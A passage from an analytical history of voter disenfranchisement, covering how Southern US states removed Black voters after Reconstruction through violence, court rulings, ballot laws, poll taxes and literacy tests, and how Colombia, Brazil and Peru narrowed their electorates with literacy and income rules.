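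The likely link is property tax. Counties with more Republican votes and more Black officeholders taxed property more heavily and spent the money on schools. Losing the vote did not take away the education people had already received. In the earlier worked example, people who lose the vote keep nothing, which is too pessimistic if they have had time to use a few years of power to gain schooling or land.

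Black children attended school less in cotton-growing counties, and Frieden and colleagues attribute this to planters, who kept their land and whose sharecroppers and labourers depended on them. Frieden and colleagues also argue that federal protection achieved less in these counties. Their main schooling estimates don't quite establish this, because they treat cotton as a separate influence and don't test whether soldiers had a smaller effect where it was grown. But the claim fits what historians report about planters' control over their workers.

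### Violence, then fraud

White resistance began before the Fifteenth Amendment. Time calls the election of 1868 the most violent in American history, and describes campaigns to strike opponents from the rolls and destroy their ballots. Much of this violence was over taxes. The economist Trevon Logan found that each extra dollar of county tax per head in 1870 raised the likelihood of an attack on Black politicians by more than 25%, and that taxes later fell most in the counties where attacks occurred. Both findings fit Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites turn against new voters.

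In North Carolina, conservatives won back the legislature with gains in fifteen counties, and contemporaries reported Klan activity in at least ten of them. The fall in the Republican vote contributed more to the victory than new conservative votes did.

Federal enforcement worked when the government tried it. Prosecutions under the Enforcement Acts and armed resistance by Black communities had suppressed the Klan by 1872. That year Congress restored political rights to most of the former Confederates it had excluded. After the financial panic of 1873, many voters blamed the Republicans for the slump. Democrats rebuilt their party, formed new armed groups and took one state government after another. By 1876 Republicans still governed only three Southern states, and their hold on those was weak.

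Once Democrats controlled a state, they could use quieter methods. Their governors appointed the men who ran elections, and those men could stuff ballot boxes, forge tally sheets or put polling stations far from Black settlements. Sometimes officials moved a polling place at the last minute and told only white voters. When the federal government prosecuted poll managers in South Carolina for obstructing Black voters, the governor asked the legislature to pay the managers' legal costs. Mississippi Democrats drew a "shoestring" district about 300 miles long and 20 miles wide, which packed most of the state's heavily Black communities into one seat.

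None of this required anyone to touch the Fifteenth Amendment.

### The Supreme Court narrows the amendment

On 27 March 1876 the Supreme Court decided two cases that made such conduct much harder to punish.

In *United States v. Reese*, federal prosecutors charged election inspectors in Lexington, Kentucky, under the Enforcement Act of 1870 for refusing the vote of William Garner, a Black man, in a city election. Garner had no poll tax receipt because the tax collector had refused his payment. The Court held that the Fifteenth Amendment did not give anyone the right to vote, only the right not to be denied the vote because of race. It struck down two sections of the Act because they punished wrongful refusals in general and were not clearly limited to refusals based on race.

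*United States v. Cruikshank* arose from a massacre in Louisiana. After a disputed election, Black men occupied the courthouse at Colfax to support the Republican claimants to local office. On Easter Sunday 1873, a white force attacked and killed dozens of them, many after they had surrendered. Murder was a matter for the state, so federal prosecutors charged the attackers with conspiring to deprive citizens of their constitutional rights, and won three convictions. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions, reasoning that the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, restrains state governments and not private individuals. The charges about voting failed because the indictment did not allege that the attackers acted on account of race.

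After *Reese*, a state could set a voting test that excluded mostly Black men as long as the law did not mention race. After *Cruikshank*, a Black voter threatened by his neighbours usually had to seek protection from the state, whose leaders, in most of the South, had gained office with the help of such threats.

After these decisions, the federal government could still protect voters in federal elections. In *Ex parte Yarbrough* (1884), the Court upheld the imprisonment of Georgia Klansmen who had beaten a Black man for voting in a congressional election, because Congress may protect elections to its own seats. The government's reluctance to enforce the vote in federal elections from then on was therefore largely a political choice.

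### Troops return to barracks, and the first new rules

The presidential election of 1876 ended in a dispute over the returns from the last three Republican states in the South. Under the settlement, the Republican Rutherford Hayes became president. In April 1877 he ordered the soldiers guarding the statehouses in South Carolina and Louisiana back to their barracks, and the Republican governments there collapsed.

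This was the last step of a longer retreat, though histories often treat it as the moment when the North abandoned Black voters. Democrats already held eight of the eleven former Confederate states, and the army had closed nearly two-thirds of its posts since 1871. Congress paid for fewer soldiers each year but never voted to end its commitment to Black suffrage, so Black voters had no single decision to fight.

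Georgia's new constitution of 1877 included a cumulative poll tax. Before he could vote, a man had to pay the tax for every year he had missed. At a dollar a year, someone who had missed five years owed five dollars, which was a serious sum for a sharecropper who saw little cash.

Virginia brought in a poll tax at the same time, but the Readjusters, a party led by the former Confederate general William Mahone, repealed it in 1882. Mahone wanted to reduce the state's debt and needed Black votes to do it. As in France in 1851, excluded voters gained when one part of the elite saw a use for them. Democrats retook the legislature from this alliance in 1883, days after white men fired on a Black crowd in Danville.

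South Carolina's law of 1882 worked as a hidden reading test. Voters had to put a separate ballot for each office into the correct box, typically one of eight, and a ballot in the wrong box was void. A man who could not read the labels had to guess, and officials could rearrange the boxes to defeat anyone who had memorised their order. Supporters of such rules often presented them as a cure for corruption. In testimony published by Just Security (2023), the historians Downs and Masur describe the claims of widespread fraud behind the period's election laws as largely fabricated. Democratic officials committed much of the election fraud that did occur in the South.

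### Was it force or law?

Scholars have long disagreed about how much the informal methods achieved on their own. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that they had already disenfranchised Black voters, and that later poll taxes and literacy tests only formalized this. The historian J. Morgan Kousser argued the reverse in *The Shaping of Southern Politics* (1974). He estimated Black turnout state by state and found that it fell more in the years just after the main restrictive laws than in the years just before them.

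Kousser restated his case in a 2012 Los Angeles Times article, *Protecting the right to vote*, writing that "disfranchisement was accomplished by law, not by force." He wrote that large proportions of Black men managed to vote at the next election in two-thirds of the counties with the most horrific violence of Reconstruction. Black candidates kept winning seats in Congress through the 1890s. The turnout figures in *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* (Gray and Jenkins, 2024) also fit his view, since more than 60% of eligible Southerners of all races voted in every presidential election up to 1888.

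Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2025), in *Disenfranchisement*, reach a conclusion closer to Key's. They describe two stages. White Southerners first used political manipulation and methods outside the law, then turned to poll taxes and literacy tests. Black turnout fell more in the first stage.

Nobody recorded votes by race, so a 2024 draft by Jones and colleagues inferred Black turnout from county totals. For each congressional election from 1876 to 1912 in ten former Confederate states (all but Texas), they divided the votes cast by the number of men old enough to vote. The census gave them the Black share of those men in each of about 840 counties. Turnout fell from about 60% at the end of Reconstruction to about 10% by 1912 in counties with large Black populations, but only slightly in counties with few Black residents.

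To estimate the laws' effect, they used a triple-difference design, which compares turnout before and after a law, in heavily Black and heavily white counties, and in states that had and had not yet passed one. As an invented example, suppose that after a state passes a law, turnout drops by 30 points in an all-Black county and by 10 in an all-white one, a gap of 20 points. If the same gap in states without a law is 5 points over those years, the estimated effect of the law is a 15-point drop in Black turnout.

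In the two versions of the analysis with the fullest controls, the first restrictive law of any kind reduced Black turnout by 16 to 22 percentage points more than white turnout. When Jones and colleagues separated the laws by type, ballot laws such as South Carolina's accounted for a drop of 15 to 24 points. Poll taxes and literacy tests accounted for about 5 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. (The draft's conclusion gives lower figures for both without explaining the difference, but the effect of ballot laws is still much larger.) By the time most states adopted poll taxes and literacy tests, few Black men were still voting, and the new rules made their exclusion permanent, so Jones and colleagues do not infer that these laws were harmless.

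Their evidence for violence and fraud is less direct. Their simplest model includes a steady decline in turnout in heavily Black counties, which they treat as a rough measure of informal methods. Four and a half years of that decline lowered turnout as much as a law did. But the decline cannot have continued at that pace from 1876 to 1912, because the implied gap between Black and white turnout would have exceeded 100 percentage points. The triple-difference estimates also subtract anything that was happening across the whole South, including violence, so they are better evidence about the effects of the laws than about those of the Klan.

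*A Poll Tax by Any Other Name* (Jones, Troesken and Walsh, 2012), an earlier paper by the same economists, tried to measure informal methods more closely and found that lynchings reduced Black voting. It also estimated that Black turnout was already falling relative to white turnout before the laws, and that a poll tax and literacy requirement together brought complete disenfranchisement forward by 11 or 12 years. The paper counted ballot laws as literacy requirements.

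Much of the dispute with Kousser comes from how ballot laws are classified. In the later work, Jones and his co-authors put them in the first stage, alongside violence and fraud, because a legislature could pass them without amending the state constitution. Kousser counts secret ballots and tougher registration among the legal methods. A large effect from ballot laws supports his claim that statutes mattered, though it counts against his emphasis on the poll tax. It also counts against Key, because if disenfranchisement had already been a fait accompli, those statutes would have had little effect.

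The order of events is less controversial. Kousser himself wrote that violence came first and gave Democrats control of the election boards, fraud then reduced the opposition, and the statutes followed. According to the 2012 paper, states were more likely to adopt a literacy test or ballot law just after Black turnout had dropped unusually fast. Amending a state constitution usually required a supermajority or a special convention, which Democrats could hardly have won while Black men voted freely. This state-level safeguard failed because Democrats had already blocked the voters who would have opposed the changes.

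### The last attempt at enforcement

In 1888 Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and enough Black men were still voting in the South to make federal protection worth having. Representative Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts proposed a bill to let local voters petition for federal supervisors. They would watch registration and counting in congressional elections, where the Supreme Court had left federal power intact.

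The House passed the bill in July 1890 by six votes. Southern Democrats in the Senate filibustered it, and in January 1891 a few western Republicans, who cared more about silver coinage, helped set it aside by a single vote. Party advantage partly explains this. Republicans stood to gain Southern seats in the House, but they had just won the White House without a single Southern electoral vote. The party Black voters had depended on now needed them less and could put other business first.

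Gray and Jenkins present the disenfranchising state constitutions, beginning with Mississippi's in 1890, as a result of the bill's failure. The dates do not quite fit, because Mississippi's convention finished in November, before the Senate abandoned the bill. The possibility that the bill would pass may have mattered as much, since legal restrictions, unlike ballot-box stuffing, would still work if votes were counted honestly.

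Democrats gained control of the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1893. The following year they repealed most of the election provisions of the Enforcement Acts by ordinary majority. They left the Fifteenth Amendment in place. They did not have the votes to repeal it, and in most of the South it no longer stopped them from keeping Black men from voting.

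## The American South, 1890 to 1908: disenfranchisement by law

In the autumn of 1890, while Congress was still debating the Lodge bill, a convention in Mississippi wrote a state constitution that took the vote from most Black men without mentioning race. By 1908 eight more former Confederate states had restricted the vote through new constitutions or amendments. Florida and Tennessee used ordinary statutes.

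Because the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited only racial exclusion, Southern Democrats looked for other qualifications that most Black men would fail. The president of Alabama's 1901 constitutional convention told delegates that they had come to establish white supremacy "within the limits imposed by the Federal Constitution". States repealed the broad suffrage provisions of their Reconstruction-era constitutions and so blocked a federal right that they had no power to repeal.

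### Mississippi's new constitution

One of the 134 delegates to Mississippi's convention was Black. The constitution they wrote, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898) reproduces in part, required everyone to register again. A voter had to have lived in the state for two years and in his election district for one. He had to pay two years' taxes by 1 February of the election year and bring proof to the polls. He could not vote if he had been convicted of any of nine crimes. From 1892 he also had to be able to read any section of the state constitution, or to understand it or give "a reasonable interpretation" of it when an official read it to him.

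Mississippi's supreme court later explained how these rules worked. Since the convention could not discriminate against Black people as a race, the judges wrote, it "discriminates against its characteristics". They described Black Mississippians as landless, "migratory within narrow limits", and prone to furtive crimes rather than the robust crimes of whites. This racist description closely matches the rules. Landless men had trouble paying the tax, and men who often moved short distances failed the requirement to live in one district for a year. The list of disqualifying crimes included theft and arson but not murder.

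Before the convention, 189,884 Black men and 118,890 white men were on Mississippi's voter rolls. By 1892, only 8,615 Black men and 68,127 white men had qualified to vote, according to Pildes's *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon* (2000). The rules had removed more than 95% of Black voters and over 40% of white voters.

Some of the men behind these rules also wanted to keep poor white people from voting. Pildes describes them as mostly wealthy landowners in the conservative wing of the Democratic Party, who publicly promised to protect every white voter while designing rules that would exclude poor ones. In several states they acted after their opponents did well in elections. In Arkansas, an alliance of poor white farmers and Black Republicans won 45.9% of the vote for governor in 1888 and 44.5% in 1890. The legislature introduced a secret ballot in 1891 and proposed a poll tax in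 1892. A similar alliance won North Carolina's governorship in 1896. Democrats retook the legislature in 1898 in a campaign of violence, and two years later they amended the state constitution.

The end of federal enforcement allowed Southern Democrats to disenfranchise voters, and opponents' success at the polls often prompted them to do so, as it had in France in 1850. Texas and Georgia fit this pattern less well, because the Populists, the farmers' party of the 1890s, had already faded there. Democratic leaders in those states seem to have wanted to prevent another such challenge.

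### How each device chose its targets

The poll tax was a flat charge a man had to pay before he could vote. Most Southern states charged $1 a year, while Alabama, Texas and Virginia charged $1.50 and Mississippi $2, according to Gray and Jenkins's *Estimating Disenfranchisement in U.S. Elections, 1870-1970*. Voters often had to pay six to nine months before the election. In Alabama, as in Georgia, unpaid taxes accumulated. Alabama taxed men from 21 to 44, so a man who had never paid could eventually owe about $36.

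Several states made little effort to collect the poll tax. Mississippi did not let officials seize property to recover it, and North Carolina let them pursue only property already assessed for tax. Virginia could not enforce payment until the tax was three years overdue. These rules were poorly suited to raising revenue, which suggests that the states preferred poor men not to pay.

Literacy tests excluded many Black men because slavery and poor schools had left them unable to read. The tests also threatened to exclude illiterate whites, so states added exceptions that officials could apply as they chose. Under an understanding clause, a registrar could read an easy passage to a white applicant and a hard one to a Black applicant, then decide whether each had explained it well enough. Alabama's temporary rules let men "of good character" register if the registrar judged that they met that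 description and understood the duties of citizenship.

Louisiana was still using a later version of the understanding test in the 1960s. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana struck it down in *United States v. Louisiana* (1963). The court's examples of passages a registrar might choose included a list of the writs that appeal courts may issue and a single sentence on freedom of worship. The sentence on worship looks easier, but a hostile registrar could always decide that the applicant had explained it badly.

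Much of the effect of literacy tests in the South probably came from the discretion of the officials who applied them. Between 1889 and 1913, nine states outside the South also began to require voters to read English, according to the teaching website History Matters. But *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* finds that literacy tests outside the South lowered turnout by less than one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect.

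Grandfather clauses used a date to exempt white men from these tests. Louisiana excused anyone who could vote on 1 January 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. That was two months before Congress gave Black men in the South the vote, so almost no Black family could benefit. The exemption was open only briefly, and men who did not claim it before 1 September 1898 were "forever denied the right to do so", according to the text reprinted in BlackPast's *(1898) Louisiana Grandfather Clause* (2010). Virginia, Alabama and Georgia instead exempted war veterans and their sons or descendants. In principle this included Black men who had fought for the Union, but it helped far more families of Confederate soldiers.

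In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's grandfather clause. The decision restored the vote to very few Black men, because it left the literacy tests in place. As Pildes points out, its main practical effect was to expose more illiterate whites to the tests.

The white primary openly admitted only white voters. By the early twentieth century, Democrats won nearly every general election in the South, so the party's primary effectively decided who took office. After *Cruikshank*, supporters of the white primary could argue that a party was a private club, outside the reach of the equal-protection rule. Texas weakened that defence by writing the exclusion into state law, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1927. Party rules and private associations replaced the law, and the Court struck those down in three more Texas cases, ending in 1953. The most important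 was *Smith v. Allwright* in 1944. Southern states then fell back on literacy and understanding tests that many registrars had hardly used for years.

### Louisiana's rolls before and after 1898

Louisiana's constitution of 1898 required every voter to register again and to pass a literacy or property test unless the grandfather clause covered him. The convention's delegates had agreed in advance to put the constitution into effect without a popular vote, according to the Louisiana history site 64 Parishes.

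Accounts of the constitution's effect usually begin with the fall in the number of Black men registered to vote, from 130,334 in 1896 to 5,320 in 1900. For 1904, SimpleStudy's *Excluding Black Voters (Edexcel A-Level History)*, a set of school revision notes, gives 1,342, while the Equal Justice Initiative gives about 1,000. Kousser's percentages, which Pildes reprints, suggest a number closer to 1,342. They also show that most of the fall came before the constitution.

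| Date | Rules in force | White men registered | Black men registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1896 | Old rules | 96.3% | 93.0% |
| January 1897 | Old rules | 103.2% | 95.6% |
| January 1898 | New registration laws | 46.6% | 9.5% |
| 1902 | Constitution of 1898 | 58.9% | 2.9% |
| 1904 | Constitution of 1898 | 52.5% | 1.1% |

A registration rate of 103.2% is impossible, so officials must have padded the rolls, probably to make ballot-box stuffing harder to notice. The 130,000 figure therefore overstates how many Black men could vote freely in 1896. Even so, Black registration fell by 86 percentage points in the year before January 1898, after ordinary statutes had changed the registration rules but before any convention had met.

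The constitution disenfranchised most of the remaining Black voters, while white registration partly recovered. It also made the exclusion harder to reverse, so constitutional protection now served the people who had taken the vote away. The delegates based seats in the legislature on total population, so white voters in mostly Black parishes gained influence because neighbours who could no longer vote still counted toward representation.

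### Referendums on taking away the vote

In most states, politicians needed voters' approval at some stage to change the constitution, and they often kept the voters' role as small as possible. South Carolinians approved a convention in 1894 by 31,402 votes to 29,523, and Virginians approved one in 1900 by 77,362 to 60,375. Neither state held a popular vote on the constitution that followed. Virginia's delegates voted 47 to 38 to proclaim theirs in force, apparently because they doubted that voters would agree to disenfranchise themselves.

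Gray and Jenkins (2024), in *Popular Support for Disenfranchisement in the United States*, collected county returns for thirteen referendums on conventions, constitutions and amendments in nine states between 1892 and 1911. Ten passed. To check whether officials had counted honestly, they first simulated honest results. They assumed that almost no Black voters would support their own exclusion and that whites would support it more strongly where more Black people lived. Under these assumptions, total support should rise with the Black share of a county's population, then fall in counties with large Black majorities because they had few white voters to vote yes.

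Returns in Maryland, South Carolina, Virginia and Georgia roughly followed that pattern. But in Alabama, Arkansas and North Carolina, reported support kept rising and was highest in the counties with the largest Black populations. Bertie County, North Carolina, was 57.6% Black and reported 73.7% in favour of disenfranchisement in 1900. If Black and white residents had voted at the same rate and no Black voters had been in favour, 173% of white voters would have had to support it.

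For higher white turnout to explain the result, whites would have had to turn out at nearly four times the Black rate, even if every white voter voted yes. That figure follows from Gray and Jenkins's own assumptions, but they understate the gap, writing that white turnout would have needed to be 73% higher than Black turnout. The returns cannot show whether officials kept Black men from voting or invented votes. In North Carolina, where Democrats had tightened registration in 1899, officials may have done both.

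The same data suggest that some poor whites saw that disenfranchisement threatened them too. In mostly white counties, support for it was lower where the Populists had done well in 1892. In heavily Black counties, the relationship reversed. Gray and Jenkins suggest that poor whites there put race before a possible alliance, but the election returns from those counties are also the least believable.

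Maryland's voters rejected three amendments to disenfranchise Black men. The state had not joined the Confederacy, and its Republicans could still win elections with Black support. Immigrants feared that the first two amendments would exclude them too. In 1911 Democrats tried to address that fear by proposing a property test for non-white men only, which lost by 83,920 votes to 46,220. The referendum requirement protected Black men's voting rights because they could still vote and had allies who needed their support. Democrats had more success with ballot laws, which needed no referendum. Gray and Jenkins (2025), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, find that the ballot changes beginning in 1901 significantly reduced turnout.

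### Why the Supreme Court did not intervene

Henry Williams, a Black man in Washington County, Mississippi, challenged the new constitution after an all-white grand jury indicted him for murder in 1896. Only qualified voters could serve on juries, so Williams argued that the voting rules denied him equal protection of the laws. An all-white trial jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to hang.

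The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction in 1898. It reasoned that the rules applied to both races, and that Williams had not shown that "their actual administration was evil, only that evil was possible under them". Twelve years earlier, in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, the Court had thrown out San Francisco's laundry regulations because officials had refused permits to some 200 Chinese owners while granting them to nearly everyone else. A Black voter who could prove similar treatment by registrars therefore seemed to have a chance of winning. According to Pildes, the politicians behind the new constitutions worried about this possibility.

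Jackson Giles brought such a case from Alabama. He could read, worked as a janitor in the federal courthouse in Montgomery, and had voted in the city from 1871 to 1901. He sued on behalf of himself and more than 5,000 other Black men whom the registrars had turned away. Booker T. Washington, the most prominent Black leader of the time, publicly advised against political agitation but secretly paid for the case.

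In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Court ruled against Giles by six votes to three. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave two reasons in his opinion (reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*). The first concerned Giles's claim that Alabama's whole registration system was a fraud on the federal Constitution. Holmes argued that if Giles was right, the Court could not add his name to a fraudulent list, and if he was wrong, he had no complaint.

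Holmes's second reason was practical. Giles alleged that most white people in Alabama meant to stop Black people from voting. If so, Holmes wrote, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them". Unless the Court was ready to supervise Alabama's elections, its order would be "an empty form". Giles would have to seek help from the people of Alabama or from the political branches of the federal government.

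The first reason is weak, because it makes a right harder to enforce the more widely a state violates it. Justice David Brewer argued in dissent that Giles kept his own right even though registrars had treated many others the same way. The second reason is more serious, because federal soldiers had left, Congress had repealed most of its election laws, and a court has no force of its own. Holmes was in effect saying that Giles's de jure power was useless unless someone with de facto power enforced it.

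But this cannot explain everything the Court did. Holmes had left open the possibility of damages, which a court can award without supervising an election, so Giles sued for them. Alabama's supreme court used a version of Holmes's first argument, reasoning that if the registration system was void, the registrars had no power to register Giles and had done him no legal wrong, and if it was valid, the law protected their decisions. In 1904 the U.S. Supreme Court let that ruling stand.

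Giles also had little hope of help from Congress. Between 1869 and 1900, the House of Representatives set aside Southern election results in more than 30 cases because of fraud, violence or intimidation. But a month after Giles lost his second case, the House faced a challenge to a South Carolina election held under that state's disenfranchising constitution and left the matter to the courts.

### A penalty that Congress never imposed

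The Constitution already contained a penalty for disenfranchisement. Under Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment, a state that denies the vote to adult male citizens, except for rebellion or other crime, must lose House seats in proportion to the share of them it excludes. A state with ten seats that excludes 40% of these men should keep six.

The clause does not mention race, so a state could not escape it by showing that its rules were racially neutral. If a poll tax kept poor men of both races from voting, all of them would count against the state. The clause therefore covered the race-neutral rules that Southern conventions used to get around the Fifteenth Amendment.

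Congress never applied it. Williams's lawyers pointed out in 1896 that Mississippi still had all seven of its seats. Disenfranchisement left each remaining voter with more influence in Washington. Before the Civil War, the Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats. Southern states could now count every Black resident and still keep nearly all of them from voting.

Party priorities partly explain this neglect. Republicans controlled Congress for much of the period but were more interested in business and in the new overseas territories, where the federal government was itself restricting the vote. Applying the clause evenly could also have taken seats from Northern and Western states that had literacy tests.

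The penalty clause was a commitment device, but only a majority in Congress could impose the penalty, and disenfranchised men could not help elect one.

### What the laws did to turnout

In *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, Naidu (2012) measured the effect of poll taxes and literacy tests by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state line between 1870 and 1920. These counties usually had similar soil, crops and labour markets, and racial violence was unlikely to stop at the border. If turnout fell on only one side just after that state adopted a restriction, the law was the likely cause.

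Each additional restriction cut turnout by 8 to 12% in presidential elections, 10 to 15% in congressional elections and 20 to 22% in elections for governor. Turnout had not been falling faster on the restricted side before the law passed. Naidu repeated the test with neighbouring counties in the same state, where no difference should have appeared, and found none. But states often adopted poll taxes and literacy tests close together, so this method cannot reliably separate their effects.

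*Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* uses elections for president and governor in every state to track turnout as states adopted and dropped each voting rule. In the South, a poll tax was associated with turnout about 18 percentage points lower and a Republican vote share about 9 points lower. For a literacy test, the differences were about 8 and 6 points. Gray and Jenkins call these results suggestive because states did not adopt the laws at random.

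These estimates seem to conflict with the small effect that Jones and colleagues found for poll taxes and literacy tests. Much of the difference is probably because Jones and colleagues estimated the change in the gap between Black and white turnout, while the other two studies measured total turnout. A poll tax that kept both poor whites and the remaining Black voters at home would reduce total turnout a lot without widening the racial gap much.

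The combined result was that turnout in the South averaged below 26% in presidential elections from 1904 to 1948, compared with 67% elsewhere.

### Schools, juries and land

Black Southerners who lost the vote in Mississippi also lost the chance to serve on a jury. Louisiana's convention went further and allowed some criminal convictions without a unanimous jury, so that white jurors could outvote any Black juror who remained. The federal guarantee of equal protection was still in force, but Black defendants now faced juries chosen almost entirely from white voters.

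Black families kept the schooling they had gained during Reconstruction, but the next generation of children had fewer teachers. Naidu found that each new restriction reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10% to 23%, depending on how he measured it, with no comparable loss in white schools. The result is weaker when he accounts for secret-ballot laws, which also seem to have hurt Black schools, so some of the damage may have come from the wider package of voting restrictions.

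Farm values per acre rose by about 3% in counties with a new voting restriction, probably because landowners expected lower taxes and cheaper labour. Farm output did not clearly rise. Using an economic model, Naidu estimates that disenfranchisement cost Black workers the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income and that landowners gained about 12%. These estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. When he compares counties across the whole South, the rise in land values is also only half as large and no longer statistically clear. Still, the direction of the results fits Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that landowners have the most to gain from undoing democracy.

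Black workers could still leave, and in the border comparison the Black population fell by 3 to 4% after each new restriction. The economic historian Robert Margo argues that the risk of losing workers led local governments to provide some schooling even to people who could not vote. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned white taxpayers that further attacks on Black schools would drive the best Black workers out of the state and leave employers short of labour.

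## Latin America, 1853 to 1985: literacy rules and smaller electorates

In the late nineteenth century, several Latin American governments used reading tests to restrict voting, as Southern US states did, although they had no Fifteenth Amendment to evade. They also demanded proof of income, and the poor men they removed from the electorate were often Black or Indigenous. Brazil cut its electorate by more than four-fifths in 1881, and Peru cut its by about three-quarters in 1895. Colombia gave every man the vote in 1853 and then withdrew it in stages.

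Spanish America had started with wide electorates. After Napoleon removed the Spanish king in 1808, governments on both sides of the Atlantic held elections to show they had a right to rule. Spain's Cádiz constitution of 1812 set no property test and gave the vote to most free men, including Indigenous men, though not to servants or to most men of African descent. Aguilar, Posada-Carbó and Zimmermann, in *Democracy in Spanish America*, explain that Spain needed Indigenous support against colonial rebels, while American deputies wanted more voters so that their territories would get more seats. Elites widened the vote while competing with each other for legitimacy and allies.

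### Colombia: a universal vote, then a patchwork

New Granada, as Colombia was then called, had already cut its electorate once. Its 1832 constitution let free men vote unless they depended on an employer, which excluded servants and day labourers. The government won a civil war that lasted from 1839 to 1842, and from 1843 a voter needed real estate worth 300 pesos or an income of 150 pesos a year. Supporters of tighter rules complained that patrons took dependent voters to the polls like "herds". Aguilar and colleagues see the change as an attempt to demobilise people who had just been at war.

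The Liberal party came to power in 1849, after no presidential candidate won a majority and Congress had to choose between them. Between 1,500 and 4,000 people surrounded the building where Congress met, in a city of 30,000, and Conservatives later said that men with daggers had forced them to vote for the Liberal. Artisans were organising against cheap imports, and peasants in the south-west were angry about the enclosure of common land. In May 1853 a new constitution gave the vote to all men over 21.

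Aguilar and colleagues argue that unrest explains only part of this reform, though it looks like a concession to a threat. The artisans, who were the most active protesters, seem to have had the vote already. The reform also took four years, and an elite that feared an uprising would hardly have waited that long. It was slow because the old constitution required Congress to approve any change twice, and the draft of 1851 still contained a reading test.

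Party competition explains more. Conservatives expected to win if the franchise was widened, and some Liberals feared that they would, because priests could tell parishioners how to vote. The Liberal politician Manuel Murillo Toro asked what universal suffrage could mean if 999 voters in 1,000 had no secure living. His party passed it anyway, and it soon helped the Conservatives win Congress in 1855 and the presidency in 1856.

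Liberals returned to power by winning a civil war. Their constitution of 1863 let each of the nine states write its own voting rules. Four kept universal male suffrage. The other five brought back tests of property, income or literacy, without any national decision to repeal the wider vote.

The national restriction came in 1886, a year after President Rafael Núñez and his Conservative allies defeated a Liberal revolt. To vote in national elections, a man now had to be literate or meet an income or property requirement. Aguilar and colleagues link the change to the government's wish to centralise power. Liberals complained bitterly about the new electoral system, mainly because it denied them seats, and their own proposals also required voters to meet qualifications. No party defended the vote of illiterate men without enough property or income, who did not regain it until 1936.

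### Brazil: the same income test, with stricter proof

Under Brazil's constitution of 1824, free men with a modest income chose electors, who then chose the deputies. Formerly enslaved men could take part only in the first stage. There was no reading test. About a million men, roughly a tenth of the population, voted in 1872, according to *La redefinición de los actores y de la geografía política* (Chiaramonti 2009), a study of Peru that also gives Brazilian figures. Only about 20,000 electors took part in the second stage.

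The Saraiva law of January 1881 abolished the first stage and let all remaining voters choose deputies directly. Estimates of the remaining electorate range from just over 100,000 to about 150,000. About 1% of the population voted in the elections of 1881 and 1885. The law therefore gave a direct vote to several times as many men as before, but about 900,000 lost their first-stage vote, the only one they had.

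Parliament did this without amending the constitution, which guaranteed the "inviolability" of political rights. Azevedo e Souza (2020), in *A dissimulada arte de produzir exclusões*, explains that constitutional reform was out of the question because the monarchy was already in crisis. An ordinary law kept the income requirement but made the standard of proof much stricter. A man who earned enough but had no papers to show it could no longer vote. The law also barred new voters who could not read from registering.

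Large landowners had pressed for the cut at two agricultural congresses in 1878, where one speaker hoped that direct elections would keep "the scum of the people" from the ballot box. They also had a financial motive. The historian José Murilo de Carvalho, whom Azevedo e Souza cites, found that landowners were supporting many dependants who did no useful work and were there only to vote. The landowners were paying for votes, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's model the rich lose money because poor voters tax them.

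In public, supporters of the law argued that voters should be competent. Saraiva wanted an electorate that "thinks and reflects" on public affairs. His justice minister said that if eight-tenths of Brazilians were illiterate, the two-tenths who could read should govern them. Ferraro's *Educação, classe, gênero e voto no Brasil imperial* (2013) uses the parliamentary record to show that deputies often cited the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill opposed votes for people who could not read, but he also held that society must first put schooling within everyone's reach, which Brazil had not done.

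A Liberal deputy, Affonso Celso Júnior, later told the Chamber that his party had accepted a narrow electorate only to get direct elections through a Senate with a Conservative majority. That may be partly true, but Saraiva and his justice minister, both Liberals, had argued for exclusion themselves.

Carvalho regards the reform as a blunder by critics of popular participation. Azevedo e Souza thinks it was deliberate, and later events support him, since two more laws cut the electorate over the next 35 years. The republic's constitution of 1891 dropped the income test but barred illiterate people outright. The number of voters roughly doubled, which shows how severe the demand for proof had been. After the electorate had begun to grow, parliament passed laws in 1904 and 1916 on registration documents and on where registration boards sat, and both laws kept qualified men off the rolls.

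Illiterate Brazilians regained the vote through a constitutional amendment in 1985, after more than a century without it. Chiaramonti dates the change to 1988, when a new constitution confirmed it.

### Peru: a reading test that moved power to the coast

Under Peru's constitution of 1860, a man could vote if he met any one of four conditions: he could read and write, ran a workshop, owned land or paid tax. Many Indigenous men who could not read therefore voted as taxpayers or landholders. Local notables decided who qualified, and elections had two stages, as in Brazil.

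In 1849, Peruvian politicians debated whether illiterate people should be allowed to vote. The Conservative priest Bartolomé Herrera argued that illiterate people of any race lacked the knowledge to vote. The Liberal Pedro Gálvez replied that excluding Indigenous Peruvians would punish them for governments' failure to build schools. Gálvez's side won, partly because Liberals hoped that voting would help form a nation from a divided population.

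In Peru, an alliance between the Democratic Party and its old rival, the Civil Party, took power in 1895 after a civil war. The Civil Party represented many of the exporters of sugar, cotton and minerals, who wanted order and rapid growth. That year Congress amended the constitution so that only men who could read and write could vote. An electoral law of 1896 introduced direct elections.

About 400,000 men had held the right to vote, according to a deputy speaking in 1891. In 1899 only 108,597 were on the rolls and 58,285 voted. At the most recent census, in 1876, about 80% of males were illiterate and 57% were Indigenous.

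Chiaramonti argues that geography mattered as much as numbers. Under the old law, even a tiny village could send an elector to the provincial college, and nobody in Lima could check the count. So the highland department of Cuzco chose 706 electors in the 1870s, although its population justified only 483. Presidential candidates could not win without highland support. The reform almost exactly reversed this regional balance of power.

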